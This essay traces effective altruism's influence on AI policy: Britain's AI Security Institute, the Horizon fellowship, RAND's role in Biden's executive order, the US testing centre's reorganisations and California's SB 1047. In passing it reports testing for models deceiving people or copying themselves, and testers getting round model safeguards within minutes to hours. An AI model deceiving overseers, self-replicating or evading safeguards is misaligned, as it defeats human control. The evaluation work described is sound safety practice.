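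A better defence of the hiring is that very few people in 2023 knew how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and most of them worked for the companies or for EA-funded nonprofits. DSIT noted that only a small number of private organisations were doing such evaluations. A government that wanted a team within months, and didn't want to draw it entirely from the companies under test, had few other places to look. But this also supports much of the critics' case, because the people were available as a result of Open Philanthropy spending years paying to train and employ them, while researchers on discrimination or workers' rights had no funder of that size.

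### Other reasons Britain acted

The institute's founding paper opens by calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The release is the obvious explanation for when the institute was founded, but it doesn't explain the form the institute took. Every government saw the same product, and most did not respond by hiring researchers to find out whether models could deceive their operators.

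Three executives told the prime minister directly that their products could threaten humanity, so he did not need to hear it from effective altruists. But the companies' influence is hard to separate from that of effective altruism. A week after the Downing Street meeting, all three men signed the one-sentence statement on extinction organised by the Center for AI Safety, and Amodei had been in EA circles for years.

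A summit on AI safety also suited Sunak politically. He liked technology, he was behind in the polls, and Britain, having left the EU, was looking for subjects on which it could still bring the US and China together. His later work for Anthropic, which critics sometimes bring up, is poor evidence of what he wanted in 2023, because he took the job two years later, after he had lost office. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) concerns that job, a paid post as a senior adviser.

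Officials and think tanks had their own reasons. In June 2023 Tony Blair and William Hague, former leaders of the two main parties, published a report calling for ten times the planned increase in computing capacity, more technical expertise inside government, and research and regulation that advanced together. Much of the institute's founding paper argues similarly that a state can't make good policy on a technology it doesn't understand, and that only governments can test for some national security risks because the knowledge required is secret. People who had watched Whitehall struggle for scientific expertise during the pandemic could accept these arguments without holding any view about human extinction.

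All of these causes could operate together, and some began before 2023. The government's National AI Strategy of September 2021 already included a promise to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously. In the same year Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher with EA ties, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. A study starting in March 2023 would miss this kind of early influence.

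### How far EA changed the agenda, the design and the staff

EA-linked people were probably not necessary for putting AI on the agenda, since ChatGPT had done that and ministers had found £100 million before Hogarth or his board arrived. They had more effect on which risks took priority. The April press release clearly describes the alternative, a taskforce that would help Britain build its own models and use them in hospitals and government offices. The possible causes of the shift to an institute concerned with catastrophe are Hogarth, who shared EA's worry but had not come from the movement; the company heads; and a community that had spent a decade making the worry respectable. EA deserves part of the credit for the third, and perhaps some for the other two.

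On **design** the evidence is mixed. The founding paper gives four priorities for testing:

- abilities that could help criminals or terrorists;
- effects on society;
- the strength of a model's safeguards;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive people or copy itself without help.

The last of these closely resembles work by Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication before its release. The centre was in contact with the taskforce before the paper appeared, so the claim that it shaped this priority passes the hoop test. But OpenAI had published an account of the GPT-4 test in March 2023, so officials could have learned of it without that contact. The institute's lack of legal power is easier to explain. It fitted the March white paper, the companies preferred it, and it let Sunak launch the institute in time for his summit.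 Many EA-linked advocates wanted binding rules but didn't get them.

The movement's influence is clearest in staffing. EA-funded organisations had trained some of the taskforce's first researchers and supplied an adviser and testing partners. Without them, the taskforce would still have found staff from universities, the intelligence agencies and AI companies, but it would have started more slowly and might well have known less about loss of control. This fits Belfield's expectation that expert communities have more effect at an early, technical stage than in a contested political fight.

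### What the institute produces

The institute, usually called AISI, had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Sunak committed in the UK government announcement to funding its work for the rest of the decade, and his successors have continued the funding. Its current budget is hard to isolate. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes another £500 million in the latest Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, but that money also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Bloomberg has called AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

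The institute's most widely used product is Inspect, free software for testing models, released in 2024. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, each with a correct answer or some other standard for success. A solver runs the model on each task, either with a simple prompt or as an agent that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a scorer marks the result. Because every part is reusable, a second laboratory can run the same test on a different model and compare the scores. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States.

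AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, covering tests of more than 30 models. Models could complete about half of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. AISI's testers found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined, although this was getting harder. Getting round the safeguards against biological misuse took them about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. In a more recent comparison, AISI found that the leading open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

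Findings like these are useful to ministers whatever one thinks of EA, though it is harder to say how much safer they make the public. AISI has reported dozens of vulnerabilities to developers, and companies have strengthened safeguards after its tests, but companies also run their own tests and would have found some of the same problems.

Praise for the institute also needs checking for ties. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) presents it as the anchor of Britain's leadership on AI governance, and Luke Cavanaugh was a summer fellow at GovAI at the time. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has no such connection as a body, reached a similar view in November 2026, and its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI's work invaluable.

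### From safety to security

Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 general election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Many observers took the new name as an attempt to stay on good terms with Washington.

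The change was substantive, since the founding paper had named bias and discrimination among the harms to be tested. Ministers dropped some everyday harms and kept the work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, although a critic of EA might have hoped that a new government would do the reverse. That summer AISI launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, meaning work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. It kept some work on social effects, and has since published a large study of how chatbots persuade people. The priorities that EA-linked researchers cared about most survived the change of governing party, though the government now described them in terms of national security.

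### What AISI can compel companies to do

AISI can't compel companies to do anything, not even to report an incident or share internal test results. Without a developer's consent, it can examine only models that are already public.

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had yet to let AISI test models before release, despite the promises made around the Bletchley summit. Access improved later that year, when AISI and its new American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. By early 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Singer, AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

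That September the arrangement broke down. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had examined them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

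The White House soon reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported the change on 12 October, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. On the same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models again. A developer can release a model within 17 days, so a gap of that length can mean that a model is released without being tested first. A British law would not have fully solved the problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might delay its British launch.

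### The promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the commitment in vaguer terms. Ministers also talked about giving the institute a statutory basis. They then postponed the bill repeatedly, and by December 2026 they had not introduced it.

The current AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. The lawyer John Buyers called this an overstatement, since copyright owners generally have to enforce their rights through civil suits and developers can buy licences. Narayan's argument also does not apply to models trained in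 California and used in Britain.

The government is pursuing smaller measures through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services. In October the Cabinet Office said it would consider ways of reporting serious AI incidents and near misses through the bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new government clause that would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based. If Parliament passes the clause and ministers use it, the system will no longer be voluntary. As of November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any statutory power to access models and of any power to stop a dangerous one.

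### AISI in late 2026

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has also kept the institute. Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI, is now one of its two directors. On 30 November AISI published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and Burnham read from it to a parliamentary committee the same day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the letter's main warning, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors stressed that they were highly uncertain about this, but were more definite that "current safety techniques have significant limitations".

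Burnham told the committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. AISI is to publish proposed standards for the G20 to discuss. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Burnham once had to be persuaded to have a cabinet minister for AI. Now he was repeating AISI's warning about losing control of the technology. This change is much better evidence of the institute's influence than the number of countries that have copied it.

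Burnham's view is weaker evidence of EA's influence, because he might have reached it without AISI, though probably later and with less technical detail. By the end of 2026 AI agents had broken into government systems in several countries, and he had seen an attack on his own welfare department that he believed AI had assisted. He offered the companies AISI's help with independent evaluation and asked them to be transparent, but he did not commit to a law requiring them to accept evaluation.

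## Washington staff placements and the US AI Safety Institute

Open Philanthropy was paying for policy staff in the United States before there was an institution for them to join, whereas in Britain people with ties to effective altruism mostly advised on a new institution or went to work for it. Open Philanthropy recruited its first fellows for 2022, when few congressional offices employed anyone who knew much about AI, so some were already working in Washington when ChatGPT's release made the subject urgent.

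### How the Horizon fellowship works

Open Philanthropy offered the first fellows training, mentoring and help finding a host, followed by six or twelve months of full-time work in Washington and possibly a second term. It paid for everything, and applicants didn't need policy experience. The consultants who ran the programme then founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that took it over. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts Open Philanthropy's grant for the 2022 class at almost $3 million.

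The Horizon Institute for Public Service selects the fellows, and its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot says that it doesn't direct them to particular offices. Its 2026 notice lists placements in the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. An office that takes a fellow gets a specialist without spending its own budget, and the fellow gets a start in government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors at the time, but even a much lower share would make the fellowship an effective way into government.

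Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought the programme to wide attention. Horizon was then paying more than a dozen AI fellows. Current and former fellows were working in Congress, at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks including the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

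| Host in Congress | What Politico learned about the fellow |
|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich, Democrat | Worked on AI under senior aides |
| Senator Mike Rounds, Republican | Attended a closed Senate forum on AI; the office did not reply |
| Senator Todd Young, Republican | Worked on biosecurity, with "limited involvement" in AI policy |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Came straight from OpenAI; the office would not say whether the fellow was helping with his AI licensing plan |
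| House Science Committee | Worked on the committee's AI priorities under its policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act; the committee later hired the fellow |

Heinrich, Rounds and Young were the three senators working most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation, so the fellows had excellent access. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft bills, but Politico did not identify a clause that any of them had written. Congress never passed the proposal that worried critics most, a licensing plan from Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley.

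Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. Early recruitment probably favoured people who already worried about catastrophe but did not require applicants to share that concern.

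Horizon was one of a number of new policy groups in Washington. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, described several that had appeared within a few months, most of them with EA links. These ties varied a lot. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received Open Philanthropy money through another think tank, while Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an EA student group at Harvard, said he was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself.

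### Which ethics rules apply

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a federal agency can borrow staff from a university or nonprofit, which may keep paying them. Federal conflict-of-interest law treats borrowed staff as government employees. They generally can't work on a specific matter that would affect their own finances or those of their home employer, but this restriction doesn't cover the employer's donors. Congress sets its own ethics rules for fellows.

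Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought the rules were too loose. He told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that might benefit their backers. Open Philanthropy's links to the industry gave him a reason to worry. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the funder's AI policy grants, held one of the four seats on the company's board. Open Philanthropy replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that profit did not motivate its funders or grantees.

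David Skaggs, a former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign-policy experts in congressional offices through an arm's-length foundation. His complaint is more convincing than the suggestion that fellows were working for AI companies. Horizon named fellows and their hosts on its website, but Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Other organisations, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for technology fellows in Congress, so a disclosure rule would have to cover them too.

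The government pays for some staff placements. Records obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Ben Buchanan moved from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to the Biden White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, hired him after moving to the White House. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, almost all of its funding, so Buchanan had a close career tie to an EA-funded institution, but no donor was paying for his work in government. Buchanan said that he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and noted that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

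### RAND and Biden's executive order

Matheny left the White House in 2022 and became president of RAND, one of the oldest American think tanks. In April and May 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion. In September he became a trustee of the body Anthropic had set up to oversee the company. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts and that he had no financial interest in Anthropic.

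Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked in the White House with Matheny, wanted the government to license advanced AI. Politico obtained an April 2023 email in which he attached a detailed proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He described the proposal as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted to keep the proposal private because it wasn't final.

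President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required the standards agency NIST to develop safety standards and developers to report on their most powerful models, including safety test results. For most models, the reporting rule applied above 10^26 training operations. That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a large part in writing the order. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a follow-up in Politico's newsletter, described a wave of concern inside RAND about its ties to effective altruism.

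Politico relied mainly on a recording of an internal RAND meeting and on an AI researcher who knew about the drafting. Matheny himself had said that RAND helped the White House with the order, and the disagreement was over how much it had helped. The researcher, whom Liberty Nation quotes, said RAND had gone beyond technical assistance and become an "influence operation" because it was the first to recommend key provisions. RAND's spokesperson accepted that it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports his defense that doing research and then sharing it is normal work for a think tank.

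This is better evidence of influence than anything published about the British institute, because RAND admitted contributing to a particular document. But Politico did not publish RAND's drafts or compare them with the final wording, so readers cannot tell which sentences came from RAND and which only agreed with what officials already wanted. Buchanan and others in the White House knew the subject well enough to write a reporting rule themselves. Leading companies had also promised the administration in July 2023 to test their models and share information about risks.

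Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a September 2024 letter to Matheny that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). That would be a perfect score on preference attainment, but Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, only six weeks before Biden signed the order. If he already knew what was in the draft, the match shows only that he agreed with it. The order also left out licensing, which Alstott had been promoting in April, so by his own standard it was a second choice.

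Much of Cruz's letter linked RAND to what he called a censorship campaign over social media, and treated the safety tests as a way of controlling speech. Nothing he cited showed that RAND wanted the reporting rule for that purpose. He also demanded that RAND list everyone who had worked on the order and everyone whose pay came from another organisation. This was more useful, because the answers could have settled some of the questions Politico left open.

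### Paul Christiano at NIST

The administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same week as the order and placed it within NIST. The agency was an awkward fit because it is known for slow, careful measurement and for staying out of politics, and it now had to build a team for a field with few agreed measurements.

In December 2023, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to give research grants through the institute. They objected to the lack of public information about how it would choose recipients, and complained that AI safety researchers often cited one another's work without exposing it to enough outside criticism. News reports linked the letter to a planned partnership between NIST and RAND. The leaders' objections were more measured than Cruz's and harder for the institute to dismiss, because the committee generally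 supported NIST's work on AI.

VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, whose EA ties had already attracted attention in Britain. Its anonymous sources said staff feared for the institute's objectivity and felt the Commerce Department was rushing the appointment. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety in April. He was to design and run tests of frontier models under the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, who came from Biden's economic policy staff.

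Christiano was well qualified. He had run the nonprofit that tested GPT-4 and helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback. A NIST scientist could accept his qualifications and still object to how the department chose him. His appointment is the clearest case of an EA-linked person holding a senior post in an American safety institute, though it does not show how much he changed the institute.

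The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024 that gave it access to their models before and after release. In November it published the results of a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it had run with the British institute. The test covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Effective altruists cared about all of these, but officials responsible for countering bioterrorism and hacking had their own reasons to want the first two tested.

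### From AISI to CAISI

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, ending the reporting rule RAND had helped with. The rule had lasted less than fifteen months. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not depend on the order, so the institute could continue testing if it kept its staff, which was in doubt for a while. Fortune (2025) reported in February that planned layoffs might end the institute, because they targeted recent hires and most of its employees were still on probation.

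Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, decided to keep it. Congress had not established the institute by law, so he could change its purpose with an announcement, and on 3 June he did. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact with the government and would develop voluntary standards. NIST (2026) listed its focus areas in March 2026:

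- spreading the use of AI through the US economy;
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- helping people to deploy American AI securely;
- protecting it from adversaries.

CAISI nevertheless continued to test models for dangerous abilities before release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can also see abilities the safeguards would normally block. Experts from other agencies take part through a taskforce created under the Biden administration.

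### Who runs it now

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a Washington Post account that Burns started on a Monday and the White House removed him that Thursday because officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, with which the administration was fighting. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reported the department's milder version, that it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still joining. Neither account gives effective altruism as the reason.

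His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since. By October the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's preferred term for AI.

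The White House has taken more control of CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported critics' fears that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring more money to the centre, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

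The centre still publishes some research, although the same story reported that it had stopped. In June Senator Ted Budd had written to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports of an order to stop publishing test findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). But NIST's list of publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, open for comment until February 2027. Most of the evaluations the centre has published since 2025 concern Chinese models. Americans can therefore read more from their government about the risks of DeepSeek's models than about the risks of the unreleased American models it has tested.

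### What the government can require

Like its British counterpart, CAISI can't compel companies to do anything, and Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up the 30-day early access scheme, did not change that. The American Institute of Physics notes that the order rules out any mandatory licensing or preclearance, and that the White House had cancelled the signing of a reportedly stricter version in late May. The order also gave work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, so NIST's testers now work alongside larger institutions. The administration finished its framework for voluntary testing in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), had still not published it in September.

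The Commerce Department has much stronger powers than its testing centre. In June 2026 Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because they could carry out cyberattacks, and the company took down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described this as effectively a licensing regime that could spread to other companies. Alstott had failed to get Congress to adopt licensing in 2023. Three years later an administration hostile to effective altruism used trade law to create something close to licensing, without the published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing statute would probably have included.

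### What survived the change of government

| Function | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Continues, after a 17-day break in access in autumn 2026 | Continues, under agreements with five companies |
| Published evaluations | Cover leading closed and open models | Mostly cover Chinese models |
| Loss of control and alignment | Still a priority, with a £15 million research fund | Not among the focus areas of March 2026 |
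| Bias and social harms | No longer studies bias; some work on persuasion continues | Not among the focus areas |
| Leadership | Two directors | An acting director since July 2026 |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |

Britain kept more of its institute's original work, although both countries changed governments. The British institute had a far larger budget and about 20 months to establish itself before its name changed. The US institute was little more than a year old when Trump took office, and had spent several months of that time finding staff.

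Influence through staff placements in Washington mostly ended after the 2024 election. Pirate Wires found that most of Biden's senior AI officials had moved to universities and think tanks. The Horizon fellowship is the main exception, because it never depended on one party. Rounds and Young are Republicans, and Horizon was still recruiting for the executive branch in 2026. A fellow who stays in government for ten years may have more influence than a rule that lasts fifteen months, but nobody has published evidence of what the later fellows changed.

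Pre-release testing survived because people other than the early EA-linked staff wanted it. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) that Congress should increase the centre's funding and protect its work from political turnover. By May 2026, Fortune (2026) was describing Trump's team as close to adopting many of Biden's AI policies. Models that could find and exploit software flaws would probably have pushed any administration towards testing by then. The early EA-linked staff deserve some credit because the government already had a testing team and agreements with two leading companies, which probably saved it months. They deserve less credit for the decision to keep testing, which officials with no evident ties to effective altruism made for national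 security reasons.

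## SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill

The lobbying arm of an EA-funded nonprofit openly helped write SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Effective altruists' influence in Washington is harder to trace to any specific sentence of law.

### From dinners and salons to a bill

Scott Wiener represents San Francisco in the state senate, so many of the people building frontier models were his constituents. He told Lawfare, a legal affairs site, that people he trusted who worked at AI labs or ran start-ups had asked him to talk about AI safety. He went to a series of dinners and salons, where guests worried that the labs' only safety commitments were non-binding pledges. He said the first version of SB 1047 came out of those conversations. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, writes that his ex-girlfriend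 was one of the people who explained AI risk to Wiener.

Neither account lists the guests, so it is unclear how many were effective altruists. Some probably were, since the movement overlaps heavily with San Francisco's AI safety scene. But some guests worked for the kind of company the bill would have regulated, so the idea came partly from within the industry.

In September 2023 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294, an "intent bill". California lawmakers use such bills to gather feedback before they write the full text, according to MeriTalk SLG, a government technology news site. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, published by his office, describes the bill's three main ideas. AI labs would test their most advanced models for safety risks, tell the state how they planned to respond to any they found, and be liable for foreseeable damage.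 SB 1047 kept all three ideas.

Wiener then approached the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action to turn the outline into a detailed bill, and they became its co-sponsors. Nathan Calvin, then the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, gave this account in an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. Calvin has said that the Center for AI Safety set up the Action Fund to do more direct policy work after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener.

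### Who wrote it

Opponents said the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks, were the bill's real authors. The policy writer Dean Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, called Hendrycks the intellectual driving force and said he and the center had drafted the bill "in all but name". According to Calvin, Wiener supplied the aims, the three sponsors added the technical detail, and Wiener checked closely that he understood and agreed with it.

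In both accounts, the center's lobbying arm helped write the bill, which is ordinary work for a co-sponsor in California. The accounts differ on how much Wiener did himself, and neither side has published drafts that would settle the question. Nothing public shows which clauses Hendrycks wrote personally.

Several important parts of the bill came from elsewhere. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, notes that the threshold of 10^26 training operations matched the one in President Biden's executive order. Ball himself reports that the Center for AI Safety had proposed strict rules for models above 10^23 operations, a threshold one thousand times lower. Economic Security California Action came up with CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups, according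 to Astral Codex Ten's anonymous sources.

The legislature also rewrote the bill's central mechanism. In the March version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities in the finished model. If it could, and certified this under penalty of perjury, it was exempt from most of the other duties. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), quotes this objection and proposes abolishing the exemption, so that the same duties would apply to every large model. By then, committee staff and even the bill's opponents had contributed to the text.

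### Which models and which harms

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a new model only if its training met both of these conditions:

- it used more than 10^26 operations;
- the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

The cost condition would have become more important as computing got cheaper. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million. If prices then halve, the same run costs $50 million and falls outside the bill, which would apply only above 2 × 10^26 operations. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computation threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the dollar figure. No model known in mid-2024 had used 10^26 operations, so the bill covered none of them.

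The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning then became the responsible developer. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible.

The Assembly committee's staff saw a weakness in this division of responsibility. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, or 65 million times fewer. Somebody could therefore remove a model's safeguards for very little money, and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent it. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety under those conditions.

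The bill covered only "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person, and other harms of similar gravity. The bill did not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes, or harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

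### What developers would have had to do

**Before training**, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training and every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms, when it would shut a model down, and how outsiders could check that it had followed its own rules. The developer had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and information that could endanger the public.

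**Before release**, a developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance.

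While a model was in use, the bill would have required the developer to review its precautions every year and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor. A senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance. The company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or the failure of an important control, to the state attorney general. It could not stop employees from reporting violations or dangerous models to the state, or punish them for it, and it would have to give them an anonymous internal channel. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut that computing down.

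The bill would have let the attorney general sue over violations. A violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, would have carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computation cost $100 million, the penalty would have been up to $10 million for the first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. Damages could have been far larger than these penalties.

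The bill made developers liable for a disaster involving their models only if they had failed to take reasonable care, the usual standard in American negligence law. Calvin, one of the bill's advocates, argued that companies probably had this duty already and that the bill served mainly as a reminder. He estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training. Even 9% would be affordable for a company that can spend $100 million on one training run.

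The legal uncertainty may have worried companies more than the cost of testing. Under the bill, the quality of a developer's protocol and how faithfully the developer followed it were relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care, but "not conclusive", so a company could do everything it had promised and still lose in court.

### What the August amendments removed

Wiener announced a large set of amendments on 15 August 2024, two weeks before the final votes. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists them for the sponsors.

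| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No division; an existing agency takes over its main tasks |
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements | Penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuning | No minimum cost | No duties for anyone spending under $10 million |
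| Safety protocols | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions; attorney general can see the full text |
| Prices | Companies must publish uniform prices | Requirement dropped |

The change to civil penalties probably mattered most. A company that skipped its tests without causing an accident would no longer have faced a fine, though the attorney general could still have asked a court to order it to comply. Such fines are useful because they can be imposed before an accident happens.

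*California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, a TechCrunch article (Zeff, 2024), credits Anthropic with the changes. Calvin agreed that the company had asked for many amendments and that Wiener had made a good fraction of them, some in a different form. He also said that California's budget deficit was a reason to drop the new division, so Anthropic's lobbying was not the only influence on the changes.

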